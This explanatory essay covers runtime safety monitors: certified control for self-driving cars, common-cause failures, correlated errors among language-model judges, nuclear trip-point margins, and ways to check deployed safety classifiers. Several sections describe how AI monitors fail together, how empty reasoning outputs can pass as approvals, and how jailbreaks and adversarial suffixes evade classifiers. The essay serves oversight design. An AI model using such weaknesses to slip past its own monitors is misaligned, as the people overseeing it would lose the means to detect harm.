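The 2018 paper extends the method to inaccurate sensors. One version of the monitor checks whether each pair of successive readings is compatible with the model, and another also uses earlier readings. For example, the model might treat another aircraft's speed as constant, with a sensor error of at most 0.1.

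| Speed reading | Possible true speeds | Compatible with the previous reading? | Speeds compatible with all readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | – | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.75 | Yes | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.90 | Yes | None |

The monitor that compares pairs accepts all three readings, even though no constant speed fits them. Over $n$ steps, it can miss a drift of up to $2\Delta(n+1)$, where $\Delta$ is the largest sensor error. After ten steps, this is 2.2, more than four times the first reading. The monitor that uses the whole history detects the drift at the third reading. It needs to store only the range of speeds still possible, so its memory use does not grow.

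Both versions assume that the sensors work and stay within their error limits, and Mitsch and Platzer rely on a separate system to detect faulty ones. Both versions also require a controller that is safe for every true value compatible with the readings, so the controller still needs a safety margin even with a monitor. Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors for five models, including a train and a robot, and simulated three of them. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proofs to the executable program and tested the controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on how accurately the model describes the physical system, which the monitors check as the robot runs.

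### Can a simple monitor supervise a self-driving car?

The braking monitor needs to know whether there is an obstacle ahead. In a self-driving car, a large neural network usually works this out from camera images and other sensor data, a task called perception. Simplex replaces only the controller in an emergency, so the proof of safety still relies on the perception system being right. Jackson and colleagues considered giving the monitor a simpler perception system of its own, but concluded that this would not work. They argue that a monitor should have three properties:

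- It is verifiable, meaning simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- It is tolerant, meaning that it intervenes only when necessary.
- It is sensitive, meaning that it prevents accidents across a wide range of typical conditions.

A monitor that never lets the car move is sensitive and one that never intervenes is tolerant, but neither has both properties. Jackson and colleagues argue that having both requires sophisticated perception, which makes the monitor too complex to verify.

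A lidar measures distances with laser pulses, but it also picks up reflections from snowflakes. A simple monitor that brakes only when at least 10% of the laser points are close to the car will miss a nearby motorcycle that accounts for less than that. A lower threshold would catch the motorcycle but could make the car brake for snow. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from obstacles would solve this, but engineers would then have to verify that software too.

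This argument rests on experience and does not prove that such a monitor is impossible. It depends on how much code engineers can verify and how complex adequate perception has to be. Jackson and colleagues cite an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines whose proof took 25 to 30 person-years. Bensalem and colleagues argue that traditional verification methods are already hard to apply to a few thousand lines of ordinary code and are unlikely to scale to neural networks with millions or billions of neurons.

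Jackson and colleagues' solution, certified control, exploits the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. The main system has to justify each action with a certificate, which contains sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings digitally, so the main system can select among them but cannot invent any. In the snow example, it leaves out the points it considers to be snowflakes, and the monitor checks three things:

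1. Every remaining point is at least the stopping distance away.
2. The points extend across the whole width and height of the lane.
3. The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a fixed limit.

Each point shows that the laser had a clear path to it. If all three checks succeed, no obstacle that is both wider and taller than the gaps can be within the stopping distance. If the main system misclassifies a real obstacle as snow, removing its points leaves a gap that is too large, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

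The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the main system's snow filtering and certificate generation. The researchers proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used a solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. They then tested the system on a one-tenth-scale model car. The monitor let the car continue through confetti that stood in for snow, and stopped it when the researchers made the main system ignore plastic cables that represented fallen branches.

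Certified control does not make tolerance provable, because a bug that prevents the main system from producing a good certificate will cause the monitor to stop the car even on an empty road. The design works because a failure of the unverified software leads to a needless stop instead of a collision, though Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem when stopping is itself risky.

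The guarantee also depends on the sensors, brakes and low-level controller working. The laser can miss a tall, thin pole that fits between its points, and the monitor cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size. Delay matters as much as in any other monitor, because the stopping distance in the first check has to include the allowances from the braking example. The model car could not measure its own speed accurately enough, so the researchers used the stopping distance for its maximum speed. This is safe, but the monitor stops the car earlier than necessary when it is moving slowly.

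Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for systems with learned components, and instead recommend statistical guarantees for each component and for the whole system. Jackson and colleagues had explained why statistical evidence is hard to obtain from driving alone. Human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, and showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause fewer would take about 275 million miles of driving. This is close to the 300 million given by the earlier rule of dividing 3 by the limit. Any change to the software would invalidate this evidence, whereas under certified control the main system can change without invalidating the proof about the monitor.

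## How much protection do several imperfect monitors give together?

Operators often run several monitors on the same system so that one can catch what another misses. If two monitors each miss 5% of harmful cases, and a miss by one does not change the probability of a miss by the other, then both miss 5% × 5% = 0.25% of harmful cases. This independence is an idealisation, and a small departure from it can remove most of the expected benefit.

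### A shared cause sets a floor

In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several safeguards fail together. For example, a model update can shift the scores of every probe that reads the model's activations.

Suppose that a share $\beta$ of each monitor's misses has a cause that affects all the monitors, and that the remaining misses are independent. If each of $k$ monitors misses a share $p$ of harmful cases, all of them miss the same case with probability

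$$\beta p+\bigl[(1-\beta)p\bigr]^k.$$

If two monitors each have a miss rate of 5% and share a tenth of their misses, their combined miss rate is 0.5% + (4.5%)² = 0.70%, almost three times the rate under independence. A third monitor lowers it only to 0.51%, because adding monitors doesn't reduce the shared 0.5%.

| Monitors | Independent misses | 1% of misses shared | 10% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
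| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.30% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.062% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.050% | 0.50% |

Misses can also coincide without a common fault, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of all harmful requests are easy and half are hard. Each monitor misses 1% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, so it still misses 5% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each half, (0.01² + 0.09²)/2 = 0.41% of harmful requests get past both monitors. An attacker who sends only hard requests raises this to 0.81%.

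Two monitors can do better together than they would if their misses were independent. If they never miss the same request, together they miss nothing. So if each monitor misses 5% of requests, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 5%.

### The beta factor in industrial standards

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems call $\beta$ the beta factor. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, uses it to calculate the probability that a safety system will not work when needed. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the standard's formulas. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a rate $\lambda$ per device, stay hidden until the next test, and take almost no time to repair. If $T$ is the time between tests, the formulas reduce to

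$$\text{one device: }\frac{\lambda T}{2},\qquad\text{two devices, either sufficient: }\frac{[(1-\beta)\lambda T]^2}{3}+\frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}.$$

A pressure sensor that fails once in ten years on average and is tested every year is out of action 5% of the time. For two such sensors, the formula gives 0.33% if $\beta$ is zero and 0.77% if it is 10%. The first figure is higher than 0.25% (5% times 5%) because engineers test both sensors at the same time, so both are most likely to be broken just before a test.

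Testing twice a year would lower the 0.77% to 0.32%, because it would catch both shared and independent failures sooner. More frequent testing would not help with a classifier that always misses a certain kind of request, because a routine check that the classifier is running does not test for that weakness.

Estimating $\beta$ takes a good deal of judgement. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat) describes the standard's method, a scored checklist of 37 questions about eight kinds of defence against common causes. According to the trade site Instrumentation Tools, many plants use values between 1% and 5%, and poor engineering practice can make the true value much higher.

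The basic model also assumes that a common cause disables every device, but it might disable only two of three. A system that needs two working devices would then fail, while a system that needs only one would still work. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* therefore multiplies $\beta$ by a factor that depends on the voting arrangement.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

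Redundant hardware works well partly because devices wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that this reasoning does not automatically apply to software, which fails because of design faults. N-version programming is meant to make these faults differ by having several people write the same program separately. The system then uses the output that most versions agree on.

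Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program, counting any difference as a failure.

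The programs were reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.07%, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

When one program failed, another chosen at random also failed about 1.8% of the time, calculated from the published counts. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been 0.05%. This small overlap greatly reduced the benefit of majority voting. Groups of three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs, some 18 times less often than a single program. With independent failures, they would have failed more than 600 times less often.

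Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. The shared faults found in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students. They objected that the programmers had followed no prescribed development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was small. They also said their own experiments had found very few identical faults.

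Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They point out that the UCLA experiments did not test for independence, and that different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They also cite a later NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part. The study used a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and the programs again did not fail independently. The average failure rate was 0.6% for single programs and 0.02% for groups of three.

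The NASA study makes it unlikely that careless development alone explains the original result. A better development method might still reduce shared failures, but Knight and Leveson knew of no controlled comparison that had tested this. They concluded that independence did not hold for this one problem, so calculations that assume it may overstate reliability. They did not claim that N-version programming is useless.

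The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new interest in N-version programming because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. The benefit depends partly on whether the models make different mistakes.

### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

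Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A monitor that only approves or blocks also has just one way to be wrong on each case, so the important quantity is how often two monitors err on the same case. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that, for two-way decisions, can be reduced to

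$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected under independence. For two models with 90% accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Across 130 models, similarity increased with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

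A monitor can share errors with the model it monitors as well as with other monitors. Goel and colleagues had language models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

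In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families. Each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. If their errors had been independent, the chance of all nine being wrong on even one pair would have been about 4%, but they were all wrong on 51. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

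Kohli summarises the overlap with an effective number of judges. If $\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, $k$ judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}.$$

With $\phi=0.39$, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges cannot raise this effective number above $1/\phi$, or about 2.6. The effective number measures how precisely a panel's average error rate can be known, but it does not determine how often all the judges are wrong together, which matters more for safety.

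People disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, so some "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and to 2.0 on a separate test of choosing the better of two answers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 choices between two answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as they would if they were independent. Ten judges, built from five smaller open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 on a larger set of choices.

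Incorrect reference labels may account for part of the 0.56, because accurate judges all appear wrong on a mislabelled case. If two independent judges each had a true error rate of 5% and 3% of the labels were wrong, their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors had little effect on the correlation among the ten open-model judges, but those judges make far more real errors, so label errors affect their correlation less.

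If two monitors each miss a fraction $p$ of harmful cases and their misses have correlation $\phi$, they both miss $p^2+\phi p(1-p)$ of the cases. When each misses 5%, this joint miss rate is 2.1% at a correlation of 0.39 and 2.9% at 0.56. At 0.56, the second monitor catches only about 42% of what the first misses. The studies measured errors in answering and judging, so the correlation for detecting harmful requests could be higher or lower.

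Combining strong and weak models can help. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of leading and open models had a correlation of only 0.07, although the large difference in their error rates limited the possible correlation to about 0.5. A panel of both kinds chose correctly 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better than the leading models, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

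### Any alarm, or agreement between monitors

The operator also has to decide how many monitors must raise an alarm before the system acts. If one is enough, misses fall but false alarms add up, for the same reason they do over the steps of a task. Requiring all the monitors to agree reduces false alarms, but misses then add up because a miss by any one monitor keeps the system from acting.

The table assumes monitors with a miss rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In the columns marked "shared", a tenth of each monitor's misses and a tenth of its false alarms have a cause that affects all the monitors.

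| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, shared | False positives, independent | False positives, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.25% | 0.70% | 1.99% | 1.89% |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 9.30% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| At least two of three | 0.73% | 1.09% | 0.03% | 0.12% |

A shared cause of errors mainly increases the kind of error that the rule for combining the monitors' alarms is meant to reduce. In the example of a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, flagging a request when either of two monitors raises an alarm catches about four more harmful requests than one monitor does, but adds about 8,900 false alarms. Requiring both to raise an alarm leaves about 1,080 false alarms, rather than the 100 expected if their errors were independent.

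To keep the combined false-positive rate at 1% when either monitor can raise an alarm, the operator has to limit each monitor's false-positive rate to about 0.5%, which lowers their detection rates. A cascade in which a language model reviews only the probe's alarms raises a final alarm only when both monitors flag the input.

### Evidence for independence

Monitors from different companies can still make correlated errors. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and each of the three most correlated pairs spanned two companies. Agreement between monitors is weak evidence that they are correct. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that comparing judges' verdicts will not reveal an error they all share.

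The most direct evidence comes from counting the harmful cases that every monitor misses, using labels from a source other than the monitors. Two monitors that each miss 5% of harmful cases should both miss about 5 cases in 2,000 if their misses are independent, and about 14 if a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause. With only 200 cases, the expected counts are 0.5 and 1.4, which are too close to distinguish.

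The sample size is the number of cases, however many monitors vote on each. Hossain and colleagues showed this by comparing good answers with bad ones in repeated samples of 100 pairs, with ten judges voting on each pair. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

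A low average correlation can also hide a weakness that only some monitors share. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. An operator therefore needs separate counts for each kind of harm and for requests that an attacker has adapted to evade one monitor. If these requests also evade another monitor unusually often, the two share a weakness.

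Testing alone is not enough to demonstrate very low failure rates. Knight and Leveson cite an American aviation rule that is usually interpreted as allowing critical systems at most one failure in a billion hours. Supporting that figure directly at 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at such rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to assume it. Without evidence of independence, engineers can safely assume only that a pair of monitors, either of which can raise an alarm, misses no more than the better monitor would alone.

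## How can the gap be measured, and how much margin should a design leave?

A monitor's margin is the distance between the limit the system must not cross and the point at which the monitor acts. The braking car's margin was the sum of the largest possible errors, which is safe but causes needless interventions because the errors are rarely all at their worst together. Nuclear plant engineers face the same choice when they set automatic shutdowns, and they have a standard method for choosing the margin and checking it in use.

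### How nuclear plants set a trip point

An instrument in a nuclear plant trips, meaning that it starts a protective action such as shutting down the reactor, when a quantity like pressure passes a chosen value. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes guidance on choosing this value. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) accepts the method in an industry standard, ANSI/ISA-67.04.01. A draft with the same title, the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), explains the reasoning in more detail, though it was never an official position. The method has four steps:

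1. Take the analytical limit from the plant's safety analysis. The analysis shows that the plant stays safe if the protective action starts before the pressure passes this limit.
2. Estimate each error in the instrument and its surroundings.
3. Combine the errors into one total.
4. Set the trip point at least that far inside the limit.

Suppose the analytical limit is 100 units. The engineers estimate random errors of 1.0 for the sensor's accuracy, 1.5 for changes in temperature, 0.5 for the test equipment and 1.0 for drift between tests. The sensor also has a constant bias that makes it read 0.5 too low. The usual way to combine random errors is the root-sum-square, and the bias is then added in full:

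$$\sqrt{1.0^2+1.5^2+0.5^2+1.0^2}+0.5=2.12+0.5=2.62.$$

This gives a trip point of 97.4. Straight addition gives a total of 4.5 and a trip point of 95.5.

Root-sum-square gives a smaller total than straight addition because independent errors partly cancel. The NRC's draft accepts it only if the errors are statistically independent and follow normal distributions, or distributions that a normal distribution safely encloses. The bias is kept outside the root because it always acts in the same direction. Straight addition does not require the random errors to be independent, because it allows for all of them acting in the same direction too.

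Engineers can also mix the two methods. If temperature affects both the reading and the drift, engineers can add those two errors first and then combine the sum, 2.5, with the others by root-sum-square. The total is 3.24, which puts the trip point at 96.8.

The table shows how much the probability that the instrument trips only after the pressure has passed 100 depends on whether the errors are independent. It assumes that each error is normally distributed and stays within its estimate 95% of the time.

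| Trip point | All errors independent | Temperature and drift errors move together | All errors move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.4 (root-sum-square) | 2.5% | 6.4% | 14.9% |
| 96.8 (mixed) | 0.57% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| 95.5 (straight addition) | 0.01% | 0.21% | 2.5% |

Each method gives 2.5% when its own assumption holds, the same figure the draft derives for a trip point placed a full allowance inside the limit. This figure covers only measurement error. Equipment failures and software faults add to it.

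A larger margin causes more needless trips. If the errors are independent and the pressure rises harmlessly to 97, the instrument set at 95.5 trips about 82% of the time, compared with 21% for the one set at 97.4. When needless trips become a problem, the draft recommends more accurate equipment or more frequent calibration, and strongly advises against reducing the margin.

The error budget, a list of the errors and their sizes, shows which improvements are worth making. Halving the temperature error moves the root-sum-square trip point from 97.4 to 97.8. Halving the test equipment's error moves it by less than 0.05, because small errors contribute very little once squared. Correcting the bias moves it by the full 0.5, even though the bias is one of the smallest errors in the budget.

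### How good the estimates have to be

The margin is only as reliable as the error estimates, and these come from limited data. The standard requires a "95/95" estimate, a bound that contains at least 95% of all errors with 95% confidence. By the minimum-sample formula used earlier for thresholds, the largest of 59 independent measured errors is such a bound. If the errors are normally distributed, fewer measurements are enough, but the bound has to be wider. With ten measurements, it extends 3.38 sample standard deviations either side of the mean, compared with 1.96 if the distribution were known exactly. If there are too few data even for this, the engineers must choose a limit they can justify and document their reasons.

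The allowance for sensor drift depends on whether drift in one period is assumed to be independent of drift in the next. The NRC's 2021 guide describes a sensor whose manufacturer allows for drift of 0.25% of its range every six months, in a plant that recalibrates it every 24 months. If drift in each of the four periods is independent, root-sum-square gives a total of 0.5%. If the sensor keeps drifting the same way, the total is 1.0%. The 2014 draft required the larger figure. The final guide reports the disagreement and leaves the method to the standard, with the principle that an uncertain estimate of total error should err on the large side.

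The calculation should also include delays. The draft mentions the time a pressure change takes to travel along the pipe to the sensor and the time a large valve takes to close. If the safety analysis has already allowed for a delay, the engineers note this and do not count it again. Digital equipment removes drift in the trip value from the calculation, because a stored value does not drift, but the sensor and the signal converter can still be wrong.

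These rules followed operational problems that the 2021 guide attributes to inadequate allowances for drift and changing conditions. The guide also reports that some plants may have run outside their permitted values. When plants introduced formal calculations, they found that the results conflicted with the trip settings in their calibration procedures. A correct calculation doesn't protect a plant if technicians set the instrument from a procedure that gives a different value.

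### Finding the idealisation that matters most

The error budget works because every error is in the same unit and shifts the same trip point, but the idealisations in a classifier-based monitor are less alike. To rank them, engineers can start from the idealised analysis, replace one part at a time with a model based on measurements, and record how the whole system's misses and false alarms change.

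Suppose two monitors, A and B, screen the million requests a day from the earlier example, 100 of them harmful. The system blocks a request if either monitor raises an alarm. The analysis assumes that each monitor misses 5% of harmful requests, independently of the other, and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Measurements then show four departures from this analysis. The last two concern long texts, which make up a tenth of the harmful requests.

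| Part replaced by its measured version | Harmful requests missed per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 1,999 |
| Rounding raises A's miss rate to 5.1% | 0.26 | 1,999 |
| A's false-positive rate on current traffic is 0.5% | 0.25 | 5,994 |
| A misses 90% of long harmful texts | 0.68 | 1,999 |
| B misses 90% of long harmful texts | 0.68 | 1,999 |
| All four together | 8.3 | 5,994 |

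The engineers can ignore the rounding, but the false-positive rate deserves attention because it triples the number of false alarms. For the long texts, replacing one ideal component at a time is misleading, because the results together suggest about 1.1 misses a day when the true figure is 8.3. The two monitors share a weakness, as in a common-cause failure, but this method hides it because whichever monitor is still ideal in the model catches most of what the other misses.

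The remedy is to also run the model with all the measured parts together and compare the result with the sum of the separate changes. If they differ, the engineers can restore one ideal part at a time to find which parts cause the difference. Here, restoring the ideal behaviour of either monitor on long texts reduces the misses to about 0.7 a day, so repairing one of them is enough.

Monitors A and B should be measured on the same recorded requests, because separate samples do not show how often both miss the same request.

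### Measuring consequences instead of alarms

Misses and false alarms are still not the final quantities of interest, because some misses are harmless and some false alarms are dangerous. The three measures from Guerin and colleagues compare what happens to the whole system. For each test case $x_i$, let $R^S$ be the safety return, which is the total safety score of everything that follows, and $R^M$ the mission return, which is the useful work done. The subscript $f$ stands for the system without a monitor, $(f,m)$ for the system with one, and $f^*$ for the system with perfect perception. Over $n$ test cases,

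$$\text{Safety Gain}=\frac1n\sum_i\left[R^S_{(f,m)}(x_i)-R^S_f(x_i)\right],$$

$$\text{Residual Hazard}=\frac1n\sum_i\left[R^S_{f^*}(x_i)-R^S_{(f,m)}(x_i)\right],$$

$$\text{Availability Cost}=\frac1n\sum_i\left[R^M_f(x_i)-R^M_{(f,m)}(x_i)\right].$$

The first two add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored system.

Suppose a car makes 100 test drives. The safety return of each drive is −1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise, and the mission return is the share of the route completed. Without a monitor, ten drives end in a collision halfway along the route. The monitor stops the car in time in six of these. It also stops 20 harmless drives halfway, and in one of them another car hits the car from behind.

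| | No monitor | With monitor | Perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Average share of route completed | 95% | 85% | 100% |

The Safety Gain is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, the Residual Hazard is 0.05 and the Availability Cost is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. Scoring the monitor as a classifier would count the six collisions out of ten that it prevented but not the one it caused.

Guerin and colleagues compared the two kinds of scoring in experiments. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and a monitor stopped the car if the camera image had too little contrast or detected objects appeared implausibly suddenly. They ran the scenario 53 times with different image faults. In another test, a monitor checked a drone's possible emergency landing zones in aerial photographs.

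| Test | What counts as a case | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Share of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Each image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
| Car | Each drive | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |
| Drone | Each possible landing zone | 0.805 | 0.195 | – | 81% |
| Drone | The landing zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | – | 34% |

The car's monitor seemed to remove most of the hazard with little downside when scored on single images, but over whole drives it prevented half of the accidents and eliminated 80% of the driving. A false alarm on one image ended the drive, so the loss grew with the number of images. The same happens when an alarm at any step stops an agent's task. The drone's result fell because rejecting a safe landing zone can be dangerous when no other is available.

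Accidents occurred in about 15% of the 53 simulations, or about eight, so the 50% figure is a rough estimate. The simulation also assumed that the car stops instantly, so the monitor would probably prevent fewer accidents in a real car. The figures apply only to this system in these conditions, and Guerin and colleagues warn against generalising them.

### Measuring the monitor in use

All these calculations rely on measurements made before deployment. Operators can check them afterwards in four ways, each of which leaves some errors undetected.

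| Method | Errors it can reveal | Errors it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic proof test | Drift, wrong settings, broken parts | Errors that occur only in conditions absent from the test |
| Known test cases inserted into live traffic | Lost detections of familiar harms, at any point between input and response | Misses of unfamiliar harms |
| Running the monitor without letting it act | False alarms on real traffic, delays, excessive workload | Misses, and the effects of the monitor's own actions |
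| Human review of a random sample of unflagged cases | Misses of any kind that reviewers can recognise | Rare misses, unless the sample is very large |

Technicians in a nuclear plant periodically proof-test an instrument by raising its input until it trips, then compare the result with the setting they left at the previous test. The NRC's draft distinguishes this measured value from the pressure at which the instrument would actually trip in operation, which nobody can know exactly. Temperature or an earthquake during an accident could shift the actual trip pressure further.

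The technicians need a tolerance for how far the value may have moved between tests. In the example, sensor accuracy, test equipment and drift can all change the value, and the root-sum-square of these errors is 1.5. If the plant used the full margin of 2.6 as the tolerance, an instrument that had moved by 2 would pass. When in doubt, engineers should therefore choose a larger margin but a smaller tolerance. The draft recommends a tolerance that contains 95% of the changes expected in a healthy instrument, so one healthy instrument in 20 will fail the check.

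A large change towards earlier tripping also matters, although it creates no immediate danger. It can mean the instrument is faulty, or that the engineers underestimated its errors and so set the wrong margin. Under the draft, plants should revise the calculation when test results contradict it.

The equivalent for a classifier is to run a stored set of labelled cases through the deployed version at regular intervals and after every update. The label-free rate check does this for harmless prompts. A stored set can reveal a changed model or a rounding fault, but it can't reveal a change in users' requests because its cases stay the same.

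An operator can also send known harmful requests through the live system and check that an alarm reaches the person or program that should respond. This tests parts that a proof test of the classifier alone would miss, such as queues, time limits and the reviewers. The operator has to label the requests so that nobody acts on them as real attacks, but hide the label from the monitor and the reviewers.

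A few inserted cases quickly reveal a complete failure, but a gradual loss takes more cases to detect. If the detection rate should be 90%, about 100 cases are needed for a 90% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, with a 5% chance of a false warning. A result of 90 detections in 100 is compatible with a true rate between 82% and 95%, and that range applies only to harms like those in the test.

Tests also have to include harmful cases, because a monitor can work on harmless cases and fail on harmful ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports an example involving language models that reason before they answer. Operators can cap the number of tokens a model generates, and hidden reasoning counts towards the cap. Three such models, used as monitors, returned no score for any of 100 prompts when the cap was 16 tokens, but scored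 almost all of them correctly when it was 500.

Between these extremes, the result depended on the prompt. With a cap of 80 tokens, OpenAI's o3 returned a score for only 13% of the harmful prompts, but a curve that Leong fitted to the data suggests it would return one for over 99% of simple harmless prompts. The harmful prompts were also longer and ended in text designed to fool a classifier, so harmfulness may not be the cause of the difference. An empty answer produces no error message, and software that treats it as a score of zero would approve the request.

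Operators can let a new monitor score live traffic and record its alarms without acting on them, while the existing safeguards remain in charge. This shows how many alarms the monitor raises and how long scoring takes. Reviewers can then read the alarms to find out how many are false. The example monitor raises about 10,000 alarms a day, so they would read a sample.

The method cannot show what happens when the monitor acts. A defibrillator that only recorded its decisions would not have revealed the cycle of shocks in the boy's case. Users may reword requests that a monitor refuses, and attackers may use the refusals to learn where the threshold is.

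**Reviewing unflagged cases.** The other methods can all miss a kind of harm that nobody thought to test. A random sample of the requests that the monitor approved can include such harms, but harmful requests are so rare that the sample has to be very large. The example monitor approves about 990,000 requests a day, including the ten harmful ones it misses. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of them has about a 1% chance of finding a miss. A reviewer who finds none in 3,000 can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.1% of approved requests are harmful. That allows up to 990 misses a day, ten times the true number of harmful requests.

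Reviewers' mistakes make rare misses even harder to measure. If a reviewer wrongly labels one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful, a sample of 1,000 will contain, on average, about one false miss and 0.01 real ones. A second reviewer therefore needs to check every apparent miss.

Sampling some requests more heavily makes the review more efficient. Suppose that eight of the ten misses are among the 1% of approved requests with the highest scores. A sample of 1,000 from this group would contain about 0.8 misses on average, 80 times as many as a purely random sample. Because the reviewer reads only a tenth of the group, the operator has to count each miss found there as about ten. The other two misses have low scores and would almost never appear, so part of the sample should still come from the rest of the traffic.

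### Detecting a change in traffic as it happens

Labels from human review arrive slowly, so operators would like a warning that needs none. Leong tested one for safety classifiers. The method compares the classifier's most recent scores with a fixed set of earlier ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

$$D_w=\sup_x\left|\hat F_w(x)-\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|.$$

Here $\hat F_w(x)$ is the share of the last $w$ scores that are at or below $x$, and $\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the same share in the reference set. The statistic is the largest difference between the two. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.35.

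Leong tested four classifiers, two small ones and two based on large language models. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind:

- harmful prompts in different words
- prompts that mix languages
- harmful requests placed inside long texts
- jailbreaks from public collections
- prompts ending in text optimised to fool a classifier

With 20 random orderings and windows of 100 and 200 scores, this made 800 tests. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the detector on 50 streams without a change, recorded the statistic's highest value in each, and took the 97th percentile of these values. A test counted as a success if the alarm came after the change and there was no alarm in a parallel stream without a change.

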